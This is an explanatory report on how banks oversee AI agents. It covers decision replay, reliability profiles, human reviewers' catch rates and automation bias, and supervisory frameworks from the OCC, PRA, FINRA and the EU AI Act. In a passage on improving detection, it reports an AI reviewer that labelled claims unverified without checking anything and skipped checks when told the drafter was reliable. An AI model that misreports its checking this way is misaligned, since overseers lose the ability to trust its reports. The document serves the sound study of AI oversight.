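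A replay can fail even when no agent is involved. Han trained a conventional credit model on 5,808 past borrowers and then a second version on 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but they produced different decisions on 23 of 1,937 test applications, all of them close to a threshold. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.80% to 54.88%, just below the 55% at which the bank denies a loan, so the newer model referred the case to a person. An auditor who had only the newer model would conclude that the bank should never have denied that loan. At the same rate, a lender with 100,000 applications would have about 1,200 decisions that its current model would not reproduce. In this case, the bank can easily solve the problem by keeping a copy of the old model.

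Reproducing a decision doesn't show that it was a good one, either. In another of Han's experiments, a small AI model with its temperature set to zero assessed 32 real credit applications and gave exactly the same answers and reasoning every time. But it approved all 32, including 12 that the older credit model had denied.

The way a bank arranges its agents can also change the decisions they make. In Han's experiments, a single agent and a team of ten used the same AI model to judge the same 32 invented cases. Each made the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. A chain of 40 agents passing reports along escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent had cleared. Han used small models, so current systems may not fail in the same way. But a bank that adds agents to a process should test the whole process again, even if the AI model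 stays the same.

Han concludes that a bank that can't keep enough evidence should either delegate less or run the AI model on its own computers. This seems too strict for many actions. Banks can't replay a loan officer's judgment, and examiners accept a file that shows what the officer knew and which policy applied. For a closed alert or a supplier payment, stored data and tool responses would probably be enough. Replay matters more when the bank must give someone the actual reason for a decision, such as when it rejects a loan application, because the only good test of a stated reason is to change the factor it cites and run the same system again.

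Replay also helps a bank monitor an agent that is still in use. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, warn that a vendor's update can change the results of a trading strategy without setting off any alert, because no single component has broken. They propose tracking regret, the extra cost of making decisions without knowing the true costs in advance. A firm can calculate an upper limit on regret from past decisions and their costs alone. If it can also rerun the decision process, it can calculate the exact figure, even without access to the model's weights. So far they have demonstrated the method only on artificial data.

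### Reliability profiles

Test results and records are hard to compare when every bank describes its agents differently. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each agent. Mike Hsu led the OCC as acting comptroller, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project. A profile makes one claim that tests can disprove: that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary has four parts:

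- how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from T0 (it only suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time)
- the setting, including the task, data, customers and country
- the actions it may and may not take, in twelve classes that run from reading data to creating other agents
- the controls around it, such as spending caps and logs

Their example is an agent that handles alerts about retail customers' payments. It may read case data, analyse it, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. It must not invent facts in a report, and a single invented fact blocks the profile, however good the average score. The profile lasts one month, or until the bank makes a material change to the AI model, the tools, the controls or the types of case.

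The evidence behind an agent's profile can have three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. This takes little effort and can still reveal a conflict, such as an agent that is supposed to have read-only access but has a password that lets it change data. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own systems, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. A profile covers the agent's actions, setting, controls and independence, and its overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified the first three but the bank has only asserted how independently the agent works, the profile is at Level 1.

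Writing a profile for every agent would be impractical at a bank like BNY, where 20,000 employees build agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest a separate profile for such a platform, which limits what any agent built there can do. This saves a lot of work, but a fault in the platform would invalidate all its agents' profiles.

The scheme is still a draft, and nobody yet knows whether profiles predict real incidents. Hsu and colleagues also don't settle how many times to repeat a test, which greatly affects how much a bank can rely on a pass. An agent that invents no facts in 30 test reports could still invent some in up to about 10% of its reports. A bank should therefore state the number of runs next to every pass.

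The proposal is more precise than most about the limits of the evidence. Every profile lists what it doesn't cover, and the agent is supposed to recognise a case outside its boundary and stop or pass it to someone. A bank can test this with cases it knows to be out of scope, for example by giving the alert agent a case of money laundering through overpriced exports. It can't prepare such a test for a type of case that nobody has thought of, so it depends on the agent or a person to notice that the case is unfamiliar, or on a limit that works even if neither does.

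## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A bank can't be sure from tests and records how its agent will handle an unfamiliar case, so it may have an employee check the agent's work. How much this helps depends on the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have doubts about relying on reviewers and have suggested that it matters more for a firm to retain overall accountability.

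### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent investigates an alert about a suspicious payment and proposes to close it, and an employee has to approve. The approval is a control only if the employee would probably refuse when the agent is wrong. For that, the employee needs:

- relevant information, such as the customer's past payments
- enough time to read it
- the competence to investigate the alert without the agent
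- independence from the agent's own summary
- authority to refuse without penalty

Reviewers' need for information independent of the agent is easy to overlook because the agent's summary is usually the most convenient thing to read. If the agent never looked up the recipient, its summary may not mention the recipient, and the employee has to think of asking about them unprompted. Reviewers can also have formal authority to refuse an action but little practical freedom to use it. A bank that judges them by how many alerts they clear in an hour penalises every refusal, since refusing takes more work.

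Certavixx Technologies, in its *Response to Consultation*, warned the FSB about human oversight that still formally exists but "has degraded into routine approval". From the outside, this looks the same as a working control, because the bank records a name and a time for every approval in both cases.

### What review costs and how much it catches

Suppose the agent closes 2,000 alerts a day and 2% of the closures, or 40, are wrong. If reviewers spend six minutes on each alert, they need 200 hours a day, or at least 25 full-time employees. If they catch 60% of the errors, they find 24 and miss 16. If they check a random 5% of the alerts instead, they need only ten hours a day, but the sample contains about two errors and they catch about one.

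Longer reviews should catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory in which reviewers find the same share of the remaining errors in each extra minute. If they catch 60% of errors in six minutes, they catch a share of 1 − 0.4^(V/6) in V minutes, which is 37% in three minutes and 84% in twelve. Real reviewers won't follow this curve exactly, and they can't find an error that leaves no trace in the file, however long they read.

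| What reviewers check | Minutes per alert | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 6 | 200 | 24 | 16 |
| Every alert, in a hurry | 3 | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Every alert, slowly | 12 | 400 | 34 | 6 |
| Every alert, with a catch rate of only 30% | 6 | 200 | 12 | 28 |
| A random 5% | 6 | 10 | 1 | 39 |
| The riskiest 20%, if they contain 70% of the errors | 6 | 40 | 17 | 23 |
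| The riskiest 20%, slowly | 12 | 80 | 24 | 16 |

With a good risk ranking, reviewers can catch as many errors in 80 hours as they would in 200 hours of checking everything. If the ranking is useless, the 20% of alerts ranked riskiest contain only 20% of the errors, and six-minute reviews catch about five errors. A bank that ranks alerts by risk still needs to review a random sample, which catches very few errors but lets the bank estimate the agent's error rate and see whether errors are getting past the ranking.

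At $60 an hour, full review costs $12,000 a day, or $500 for each error caught. That may well be worth it to stop a money launderer. But if the agent improves and only 0.2% of its closures are wrong, each error caught costs $5,000. Reviewers also wrongly reopen some correct closures, and at a rate of 2% they would create about 39 needless investigations a day.

Suppose, in Lijo's model, that finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, but dealing with an error that gets through takes 600. Reviewers who minimise the total time should then let errors through in about 0.85% of cases, whether the AI system is wrong 2% or 20% of the time. A better system needs less checking, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the system is good enough to leave unchecked. Reviewers who trust the system too much look efficient because they spend less time on each case.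 If the system is wrong 10% of the time and they believe it is wrong 1% of the time, they do about 12 minutes less work per case, but the total time per case, including dealing with the extra errors, rises by 33.5 minutes.

Whether a bank can rank cases by risk depends on the signal it uses. *SenseAI* (2026) collected 1,439 judgments by AI models about financial news and other text, with human corrections. People corrected judgments given 70% confidence about as often as those given 60%, so the stated confidence was no help in finding errors. Probabilities taken from a model's calculations can work much better. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) sent 97.2% of the pages with errors to full review, and only 19 of the 2,702 pages that skipped it were wrong. In *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning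 and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a conventional model that labelled small firms' bank transactions was wrong 27% of the time overall and 10% of the time when its confidence was high.

A bank can't tell from accuracy alone how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

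### Why monitoring is hard

Engineers faced this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a company automates a job because the computer does it better, then asks a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors in less time than the person can, because the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

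Limited attention is one reason reviewers can miss an agent's errors. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who reviews alerts one at a time has more to do than someone watching a display, so the half-hour limit applies mainly to a human on the loop. For reviewers who must approve everything, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different problem, in which repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex.

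Loss of skill is slower and may be more serious. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A bank is in the same position if its reviewers learned to investigate alerts before it started using the agent. It may see no decline until those reviewers leave several years later.

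Automation also makes the remaining work harder, because it takes over the easy cases and a person who steps into an unusual one has to understand it first. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An employee who receives a case halfway through an agent's investigation hasn't had that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice, but a bank is more likely to see a reliable agent as a reason to cut the training budget.

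### Bankers who oversaw a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany who make lending or hiring decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a paid task. The bankers' pay depended on how much money one of their chosen borrowers gave back.

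About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

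Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. Participants who decided without a system favoured women. Those using the fair system showed no such preference, while those using the generic system discriminated against both women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice only weakly, which they call algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system's advice. Reviewers can evidently absorb a system's bias even while they distrust it and ignore much of its good advice.

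The experiment gives no catch rate because no single choice in it was an identifiable error. Discrimination in a real bank can't be identified from a single decision either. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time can't tell that the system rejects too many women. Detecting this requires a statistical comparison of results across thousands of applications. More human involvement can also make discrimination worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who receive only the cases an AI system predicts with low confidence, and warns that they may overrule favourable predictions more often for members of protected groups.

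In interviews, 13 participants said they lacked guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first. Pay can have a similar effect. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders and offered them an AI system's predictions of default and its explanations. Participants who learned that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that ties its reviewers' pay to loan performance may therefore discourage them from looking at the explanations.

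### When a person makes the result worse

Reviewers can overrule an agent when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

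The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI system by 0.46 when people alone were better than the system, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the system was better. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

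These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found nearly the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and this time AI agents did the searching and reading, with small checks by the researchers. But the two sets of studies barely overlap, which makes their agreement more convincing.

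If this applies to banks, routine human approval becomes less useful as agents improve. Once an agent handles ordinary alerts better than the staff do, staff corrections may overturn more good decisions than bad ones. However, these studies measured average performance, and a bank may reasonably accept a few more small mistakes to avoid one very large one. Both analyses also suggest that people and AI do better when they handle separate parts of a task, although there is less evidence for this.

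### People checking agents' work

The most direct evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring a stated requirement. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

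Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. At that rate, 24 of the 40 wrong closures in the alert example would pass even under full review. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Spending more time may help people find defects, or people who notice something odd may keep working longer.

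Programmers' skill mattered more than their experience with agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers (only seven people) fixed 57% of the silent defects, and beginners (only six) fixed 17%. A field study of accountants found a similar divide, according to Stanford's business school. Senior accountants stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain.

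People miss many errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. So the 60% in the alert example may be too high. Errors are also much rarer in a bank than in these experiments, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

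*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. But seeing more of the process may not help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent at Microsoft Research, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in a shopping cart that held two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

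The researchers then built a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. A bank could easily be misled if it judges a new review screen by how much its staff like it.

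Direct evidence from finance is scarcer. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Those who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59%, and the increase was largest when they had a lot to process. The analysts were producing forecasts, not approving an agent's actions, but the result suggests that a bank could make weak review worse by giving reviewers more to read.

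### What improves detection

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the system's. This prevents anchoring, in which someone starts from the machine's answer and adjusts it too little. The method is also practical for lending. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants assessed each loan application alone before they received AI help. But if an alert takes 30 minutes to investigate from scratch, doing this for all 2,000 alerts takes 1,000 hours a day, and the agent saves no time. A bank can therefore use this method only for a sample or for its most important decisions.

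Another suggestion in the same book is to make reviewers give a reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree. This removes the incentive to approve just to avoid paperwork. But reviewers can fill in the box without checking anything, as Bainbridge found with logs. AI reviewers do this too. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that another model had drafted from company filings, and told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the record unverified but looked nothing up. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required AI reviewers to copy out a key figure about the option they recommended. One model then chose the best option more often and the other less often. It is probably better to ask for something reviewers can get only by checking, such as the date the recipient's company was registered.

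Feedback looks more promising. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the increase. But feedback does not guarantee improvement. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

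Seeded errors, which the bank plants deliberately, give reviewers feedback and measure their catch rate. If a bank plants 50 wrong closures over a month and reviewers find 30, the catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The bank has to make sure that none of the planted closures takes effect. The errors also need to be realistic, because errors that are easier to find than natural ones inflate the measured catch rate. Banks can test the method with finance professionals before relying on it. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered a trial in which finance professionals review documents with seeded errors, to test whether thinking of the assistant as a tool or an employee affects their review.

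Planted errors may do less to keep reviewers alert. In the programming study, participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This small sample suggests that alertness fades quickly. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A bank can reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and revealing which ones afterwards, so that they don't blame the agent for the planted errors.

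Rotating reviewers between checking the agent's work and doing the work themselves can protect both attention and skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A bank could have each reviewer spend part of the week investigating alerts from scratch, without seeing the agent's conclusion. Investigating 20 of the 2,000 alerts this way each day, at 30 minutes each, would take ten hours of staff time. The bank could then compare the reviewers' findings with the agent's to learn about the error rates of both. The case for rotation rests mostly on inference from research on attention and memory, but it takes little enough staff time to be worth trying.

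A second AI model can check every case without getting tired. This works best when the answer can be calculated. *FormaFin* (2026) used a small AI model to turn loan covenants, the financial conditions a borrower has to meet, into formulas and checked other models' answers against them. The formulas caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct ones. A formula can't determine whether a payment is suspicious, so a bank shouldn't expect such rates for alerts. The bank can still check parts of the agent's work this way, such as whether the agent looked up the recipient.

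AI reviewers can also rely too much on the work they review. Lijo's reviewer caught every wrong figure when it was told that 30% of the briefs contained one. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed nine wrong figures. A bank may weaken its own control if its instructions to the reviewer describe the agent as highly reliable.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. In the alert example, human reviewers miss 16 errors. A second checker that catches 60% of them would leave about six, but one prone to the same mistakes as the agent could miss all 16. Certavixx Technologies therefore wants the checking system to be independent of the one it checks, with no shared models or data. Using a different vendor's AI model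 helps somewhat, though models trained on similar data may still make the same errors.

### Where review works

Review can be an effective control when decisions are rare, valuable and slow, and when the reviewer has information that the agent didn't supply. Suppose an agent prepares 12 corporate payments a day, worth $5 million each on average, and an employee paid $60 an hour spends an hour on each before the bank releases it. That comes to about 3,000 payments and $180,000 of staff time a year. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, potential losses are $15 million a year, and review pays for itself if it prevents 1.2% of them.

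The employee should call the client on a number the bank already had, not the one in the payment request. If a fraudster has changed the bank details in the client's email, the agent's file may look perfect, and even an hour of rereading would probably not help. The call can reveal the fraud even if the employee is no better than the agent at reading documents. With 12 payments a day, the bank can also assign experienced people and accept that some payments will go out late.

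Outside banking, The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts have corrected erroneous advice from an algorithm, and that operators of autonomous cars have successfully intervened when the car was getting into danger. These people could probably see the family's circumstances or the road for themselves, whereas a reviewer of 2,000 alerts a day usually sees only the file the agent has put together.

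Slow decisions also give the reviewer time to step in before the harm is irreversible, which was Wiener's concern. When a process can fail within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a person. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the process.

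## What supervisors expect of banks that use agents

Supervisors generally want people to oversee AI agents, but hardly any require a person to approve every action. They also ask banks to understand their agents, test and monitor them, and make someone senior responsible for them. Most of these requests are guidance, so a bank's legal duties depend on where it operates and what its agents do.

### Which texts are binding

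Two recent US texts deal directly with agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, gives examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "super intelligence" (SI), the office's name for AI since a presidential order this autumn. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) discusses agents at broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates these firms under the SEC's oversight.

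In the UK, the PRA's main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk management. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has rewritten its model risk guideline, E-23, to cover AI. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks, has proposed guidelines on AI risk. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a technology regulator, has published a framework for agents in all industries. The FSB has issued 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. It finished them in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

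The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is a statute:

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In force since August 2024; applies to financial uses from 2 December 2027 | Binding, with fines |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Published May 2023, in effect since May 2024 | Supervisory expectation |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Published September 2025, in effect from 1 May 2027 | Supervisory expectation |
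| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Proposed November 2025 | Guidance |
| FINRA's report (US) | 9 December 2025 | No new rules, but existing rules bind |
| IMDA framework for agents (Singapore) | January 2026 | Voluntary |
| FSB sound practices | Draft June 2026, final October 2026 | Not binding |
| OCC framework (US) | 4 November 2026 | Guide for examiners |

The OCC's framework for examiners contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will still read it closely because it lists what an examiner may look at.

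The OCC's regulation on guidance lets examiners use a text like the framework to give examples of sound conduct, but they can criticize a bank only for a specific practice that could weaken it, harm consumers or break the law. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank for ignoring the framework's advice on human oversight, but can criticize it for letting an agent release payments of any size without anyone monitoring it.

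Broker-dealers already have binding duties to supervise their business and keep records, which gives FINRA's report more force than it first appears. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that these duties change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate content.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has questioned whether expectations are enough, accusing the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected this on the Bank's behalf, citing the 2023 principles and the Bank's continuing work with firms. She said the Bank would not hesitate to act when justified.

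In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to the Bank's February 2026 summary, most participants preferred the current approach and saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. They also complained that differences between the British, American and EU approaches raised their costs and kept them from using the same AI system across borders.

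### How much control an agent needs

All these supervisors accept that an agent that summarises meetings needs less control than one that approves loans. The OCC's framework sets out in the most detail what an examiner might consider. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
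| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, in or on the loop; cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human oversight, in or on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
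| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps operating | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the others. It doesn't make AI a separate category of risk, so if an agent approves bad loans, the bank's credit risk managers should deal with that as a credit risk.

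Morrison Foerster explains that, under the first pillar, a bank may record what an agent is and is not for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. For an agent that investigates suspicious payments, the bank might write that the agent can close alerts about retail customers but not about companies, and that staff must suspend it if it stops looking up recipients. An examiner can then compare the agent's permissions with this record.

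The second pillar determines how strict the other controls should be. The OCC suggests that banks classify uses by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much the bank lets the system decide and do) and the degree of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This ranking is sensible. Knight Capital's SMARS would have ranked near the top by the same criteria, even though it contained no AI.

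Other factors can affect the classification, such as whether the bank can reverse the action, how sensitive the data are, how broad the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on it. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers, which banks don't have to adopt.

If a bank puts a payment agent in a low tier because an employee approves each payment, it might never check whether the approvals work, because the tier is low. Suppose the agent makes ten errors a day that would cost $5,000 each. If the employee catches 90% of them, the bank loses $5,000 a day. If the employee catches only 39%, the share of silent defects that programmers caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the bank loses $30,500 a day. The bank should first classify the agent as if nobody were reviewing it, then lower the tier only if it has measured what share of errors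 the employee catches.

SS1/23 asks British banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. The Bank of England and the FCA run an AI Consortium whose members come from banks, technology companies and universities and speak for themselves, not for the authorities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members said that banks often class generative AI systems as high-risk under frameworks such as SS1/23, which makes it hard to keep controls proportionate. One member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the classification, since firms already have experience with complex models.

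The OCC's approach would help here, because a tool that summarises meetings has minor consequences even if its AI model is complex. But complexity still matters when the stakes are high, because a bank needs many more tests to trust a complex agent than to trust a short payment program. It makes sense for a bank to decide how much assurance it needs based on the consequences, and how to get that assurance based on the complexity.

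Under Canada's guideline, a bank's rating of a model can reflect the model's complexity or autonomy and its effect on customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposes assessing an AI system's impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

### Understanding

Supervisors disagree about whether an agent counts as a model, and therefore about whether a bank has to understand it as model risk management requires. US guidance leaves agents out. The UK's SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method whose output can be quantitative or qualitative, so a written recommendation or a decision to close an alert can count as a model's output. Canada's E-23 includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition and describes a model's output only as "results". A bank that uses the same agent in New York, London and Toronto may therefore have to validate it as a model in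 London and Toronto but not in New York.

SS1/23 has five principles. A bank should identify and classify its models, govern them, develop and use them properly, have independent people validate them, and reduce the risk from models that are uncertain or perform poorly. The statement applies to banks, mostly larger ones, that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Breeden describes the principles as technology-agnostic, though the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. For example, a bank assessing a model's complexity can consider how hard the model's results are to explain.

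Many firms like SS1/23, but some consider part of the usual approach to validation out of date. Several participants in the Bank's roundtables said the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex AI models. They expected current validation methods to become unsustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the whole system's results. These were the participants' opinions, not the Bank's, and the summary does not name them or give their number.

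The participants were probably right about the AI model's inner workings, and a bank that pretends otherwise will produce documents that protect nobody. But the guardrails they proposed instead cover less than they seem to, because they stop only what somebody thought to prohibit. A bank that gives up on explaining the model therefore has to understand its own process better.

Participants also wanted change for a practical reason. They described second-line risk functions as cautious, partly because few people have the necessary skills and partly because these teams want to be able to prove that they meet supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. A firm that wants to launch agents faster will naturally see validation as a bottleneck, even when the checks are needed.

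The AI Consortium has tried to replace the old idea of understanding with a more practical one. One of its workshops defined explainability by outcomes, as whether people can understand how the system makes decisions and whether it behaves as intended. At an earlier meeting, a member distinguished explanations of a system's overall behaviour from explanations of single decisions, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. A bank can have either kind without the other, though a validator mostly needs the first and a rejected loan applicant needs the second.

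The AI Act focuses more on the overseer's understanding. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and notice when it behaves abnormally. They don't have to understand its calculations. For example, a loan officer might need to know that a credit agent was tested on few self-employed applicants and is less reliable for them.

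FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from January 2026, warns that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. This is a problem when staff protect clients through habits that nobody has written down. FINRA adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors ordinarily take for granted. A manager at a broker-dealer can usually guess how an experienced colleague will handle a difficult client, but may have no basis for predicting what an agent will do.

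### Human oversight

The OCC's examiners consider both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, and its framework doesn't prefer one for every agent. The appropriate degree of human involvement may depend on factors such as the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and how many it takes. Uses with more serious potential consequences may call for more direct oversight and tighter limits on what the agent can do alone.

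The framework's definition of a human on the loop includes the "practical ability to intervene". An employee who can stop an agent but sees its payments only in an hourly report does not meet this definition for instant payments, because they cannot prevent one. The same report may be adequate for an agent that moves money between a customer's own accounts, because the bank can move it back.

Volume is harder to take into account. An agent that handles more cases can do more damage, which is a reason for closer oversight, but a higher volume also makes it less likely that anyone will review each case properly. A bank that insists on approving everything must either limit the volume or hire many more reviewers. When the OCC used SI to help prepare the framework, it had only one document to approve, and it reports that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

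Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than the American texts, because it is binding and covers the design of the system. A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
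- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it develops the system itself, it also has the provider's duties. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

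None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The Act requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. A bank could let an agent decide on consumer loans and still comply, as long as competent people can follow what it does and override it. But they might not override it often enough. A warning about biased recommendations had little effect on the bankers in the European Commission's experiment, so making overseers aware of automation bias probably won't help much either.

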